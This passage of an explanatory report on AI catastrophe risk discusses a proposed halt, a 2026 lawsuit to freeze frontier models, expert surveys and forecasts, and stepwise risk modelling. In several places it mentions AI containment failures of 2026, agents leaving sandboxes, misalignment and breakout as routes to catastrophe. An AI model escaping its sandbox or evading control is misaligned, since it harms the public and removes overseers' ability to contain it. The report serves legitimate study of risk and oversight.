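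Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, doesn't want to lose its benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. He also argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, whereas today's are a "gold mine of insight". But that could also be a reason to stop now, since researchers could study today's models for years without training stronger ones. However, future models may fail in ways that studying today's wouldn't reveal.

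A halt could also do harm if it were only temporary. If companies kept buying chips during a five-year halt, they could train a far larger model as soon as it ended, and the sudden jump in ability might be more dangerous than a gradual rise. A treaty that also limited chips would avoid this, but every major country would have to accept inspectors in its data centres. Governments have accepted similar inspections for nuclear material, though chips have more everyday uses than uranium, which could make them harder to control.

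#### The November lawsuit

Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to stop them from developing or deploying new models. In their complaint, they object that no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". One of the plaintiffs is Heat Initiative, an online child safety group, so at least some people who work on present harms don't regard catastrophe as a distraction.

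The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence. When the site reported on the case the next day, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had replied.

A victory would bind only the companies in the case, so the objection about China would still fully apply. The complaint also uses executives' own warnings against them. If that works, other companies' lawyers will have good reason to advise against such warnings, and the public could lose one of its few sources of information about models it can't see.

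### Which objections apply to which checks?

The objections about China and lost benefits apply to anything that slows development, including long waits, slow licensing and, above all, a halt. They don't apply to protecting whistleblowers, reporting near misses or trying to open an outside web page from a sandbox before a test. The capture objection applies to expensive duties that ignore a company's size and to rules that companies write for themselves. The fear of abuse applies mainly to giving officials broad discretion over releases, and a narrow emergency power with a quick appeal largely avoids this problem. The distraction objection is weakest against checks that also catch everyday harms.

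Only the open-weight objection applies to nearly every check on developers, because these checks become less effective once people can download an equally capable model from a company the law doesn't cover. This limits how long the checks can work and makes it more urgent to fix hospitals' and power companies' software in the meantime, but it doesn't show that the checks do harm.

The other five objections are not good arguments against cheap checks, which would probably have prevented some of the containment failures of 2026. But in Gan's model of the race, most of the danger remained unless all the developers slowed down. If that is even roughly right, cheap checks won't be enough, and reducing the danger much further would require slowing China too.

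## How likely is a catastrophe, and how good are the estimates?

Whether slowing AI development is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is, and published estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. The people on such lists often mean different things by "catastrophe", and many give no time frame.

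### Surveys of AI researchers

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

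The question specifies neither a deadline nor a cause. One researcher might have been thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen in 2030, and another of slowly growing dependence on AI over two centuries. The 5% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophic accident or breakout specifically. It also predates the containment failures of 2026 by almost three years.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is an opinion about policy, which a researcher could hold whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

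Kauk also asked 241 AI models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. But 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published human estimates, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains newer and more precise forecasts, which a standing panel made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit organisation that studies prediction, had put a similar question to AI experts and "superforecasters" in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In both cases, the question was whether AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million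 people, within five years. The median answers were:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, by 2030 it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' 2026 figures for 2100 look lower than those from 2022, but this doesn't show that experts became less worried, because the panels had different members and the newer forecasts each assume a particular speed of progress.

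The 2026 panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. Experts and superforecasters both put a 50% chance on such an event coming by 2035 if it happens. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, so this question is the closest of these to the ordinary accidents that Eurasia Group warned about.

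### Insiders and developers

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. The objection is fair, since Hubinger did not publish a calculation, but it applies equally to LeCun's 0.01%. Missing data is a reason to doubt any precise figure, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. These numbers also change easily as people repeat them. Shendruk's article changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

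Other insiders describe different disasters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei put the chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%, but such an outcome might leave most people alive. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, though "meaningful" could mean 1% or 30%.

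By contrast, developers rate their current models as low risk in their own risk reports. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hubinger, who was talking about all the models of the next ten years. Suppose a company releases two models a year, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The company could honestly call the risk low in every report, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be about 10%. The companies are also rating their own products, and a rating of "low" gives outsiders no number to check.

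### Why the numbers differ

Estimates depend most on **the definition** of catastrophe. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance to an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, but in 2022 they gave only about 2% to one that kills 800 million. Their median was 0.38% for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. One person could consistently hold all three views because they concern events of different severity.

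**The time span** also explains part of the disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Long discussion hardly changed either group's view. But when they considered a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics mainly doubted that the worst would happen this century.

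Who is surveyed can affect an estimate more than what the respondents know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a median answer of about 50% to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event on AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. Self-selection may also bias the AI Impacts survey, since 85% of the researchers contacted did not respond, but nobody knows in which direction.

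The wording of a question can produce inconsistent answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Every such case would also count under the broader question, so the median answer should not have been higher, but it was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%.

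Even the organisers of a forecasting survey can misread its results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would later say that AI progress had been rapid. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected this after readers objected.

#### Nobody has a record to check

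Nobody can check estimates of the chance of human extinction by counting outcomes, as they could if a weather forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on 100 days. The nearest substitute is to check how the people who made the estimates did on questions that have already been settled. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given an average chance of only 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, while the experts had given 24.6%.

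This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. It is weaker evidence against their estimates of danger, since a person can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right about how well people will control it. The comparison also favours high forecasts because it covers only advances that happened, so a forecaster who answered 100% to every question would have come first.

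Averages also make the experts look more certain than they are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Building an estimate from its parts

Since the 1970s, engineers have usually estimated the chance of a nuclear meltdown by dividing it into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, and estimating the chance of each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same approach to AI. The modeller describes how a hazard could lead to harm, then gives each step a probability, using expert judgement where there is no data. According to the paper, this kind of modelling of AI risk is still at an early stage.

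Suppose a modeller wants to know how likely it is that an AI system will cause a deadly blackout in a certain country within ten years. All the numbers here are invented:

1. The grid operator gives an AI system direct control of the network: 40%.
2. If so, the system has a serious fault that tests miss: 10%.
3. If so, neither staff nor automatic limits stop it in time: 25%.
4. If so, the blackout kills more than 50 people: 20%.

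Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.2%, or one chance in 500. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If the operator stops paying outside auditors and the chance of missing a fault rises from 10% to 20%, the total doubles to 0.4%. Doubling any other probability would have the same effect. If the operator also cuts the staff who watch the system, so that the third probability doubles too, the total rises to 0.8%, four times the original. Weakening several checks can therefore raise the risk more than the change in any one step suggests.

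Errors also multiply. If each of the four figures could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true answer could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 3.2%.

#### What the models leave out

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* after a workshop with 22 experts. They say that most current models treat their numbers as independent of each other, and that this is rarely justified. A model with five numbers has ten pairs that might be connected, and one with ten has 45. In the blackout example, the same budget cut weakened two links. A modeller who assumed the links were independent and changed only one would have estimated the total at 0.4% instead of 0.8%.

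Methods from nuclear power also assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail. A modeller at OpenAI in April 2026 would probably not have listed "agents turn a software service into a message board", so the total risk estimate would have left out that route to an accident. Many models can't represent feedback either, such as an early failure that leads to stricter rules and makes later failures less likely. Chin avoids false precision by mapping the steps to several kinds of AI catastrophe without assigning probabilities.

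The numbers often come from experts, whose judgment has the same weaknesses here as in a survey. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent and famous failure. An expert who estimated the figures for the blackout example in August 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face was in the news, might have given higher ones than in April without having learned anything new about power grids.

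More detailed risk models exist mainly for misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI helps criminals attack computer systems, using AI models' scores on hacking tests as evidence. This is easier to estimate than the chance of a breakout, because people have been hacking computers for decades and there are records of what the attacks cost.

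### How much would checks change the odds?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closest to an answer in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and let them revise their answers after seeing what the others had written. For each of 24 risks, experts with relevant knowledge estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm to something like democracy.

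The experts gave figures for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments kept their existing practices and added no measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
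| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

By these estimates, reasonable efforts would roughly halve the danger. But none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, so the experts did not think such efforts would make AI safe.

The study is only partly about checks, because "mitigations" could include a company's decision to improve its own sandboxes without outside pressure, as well as a law. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The direction of the result is unsurprising, since few people would say that sensible precautions make things worse. The size of the drop is more informative, but it is also a matter of opinion. Nobody asked the experts what would happen if checks became weaker than they were in 2025, which is what Eurasia Group had warned about.

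The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecasts give risks for different speeds of AI progress, not for different policies, but they are relevant here because some checks would slow development. If rapid and slow progress were equally likely and nothing in between were possible, the experts' figures for 2100 would imply a 6% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A law that cut the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 40% would lower that risk to 5.2%. This calculation assumes that speed itself causes the difference in risk and that an initial slowdown would last, but the forecasters claimed neither.

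The panellists' forecasts also depend partly on the checks they expect in future. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed 800 million people. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Because the forecasts are low partly on the expectation that governments will strengthen checks, they are weaker evidence that stronger checks are unnecessary.

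No published forecast isolates the effect of outside checks on the chance of a catastrophic accident or a breakout. Bremmer and Kupchan's prediction that the risks "will grow" therefore rests on an argument about incentives and technology, and no measurement supports or refutes it. Even if weaker checks had doubled the risk from 1% to 2% during 2025, a survey could hardly have detected the increase, because answers range from 0% to 70%.

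Researchers could learn more by measuring individual steps in the chain of events that leads to an accident. They could plant faults in a test system and count how many an outside auditor finds, or time how long staff take to stop an agent that leaves its sandbox. An auditor who halves the number of missed faults halves the risk of the accidents that depend on them, whether that risk was one in 50 or one in 5,000.
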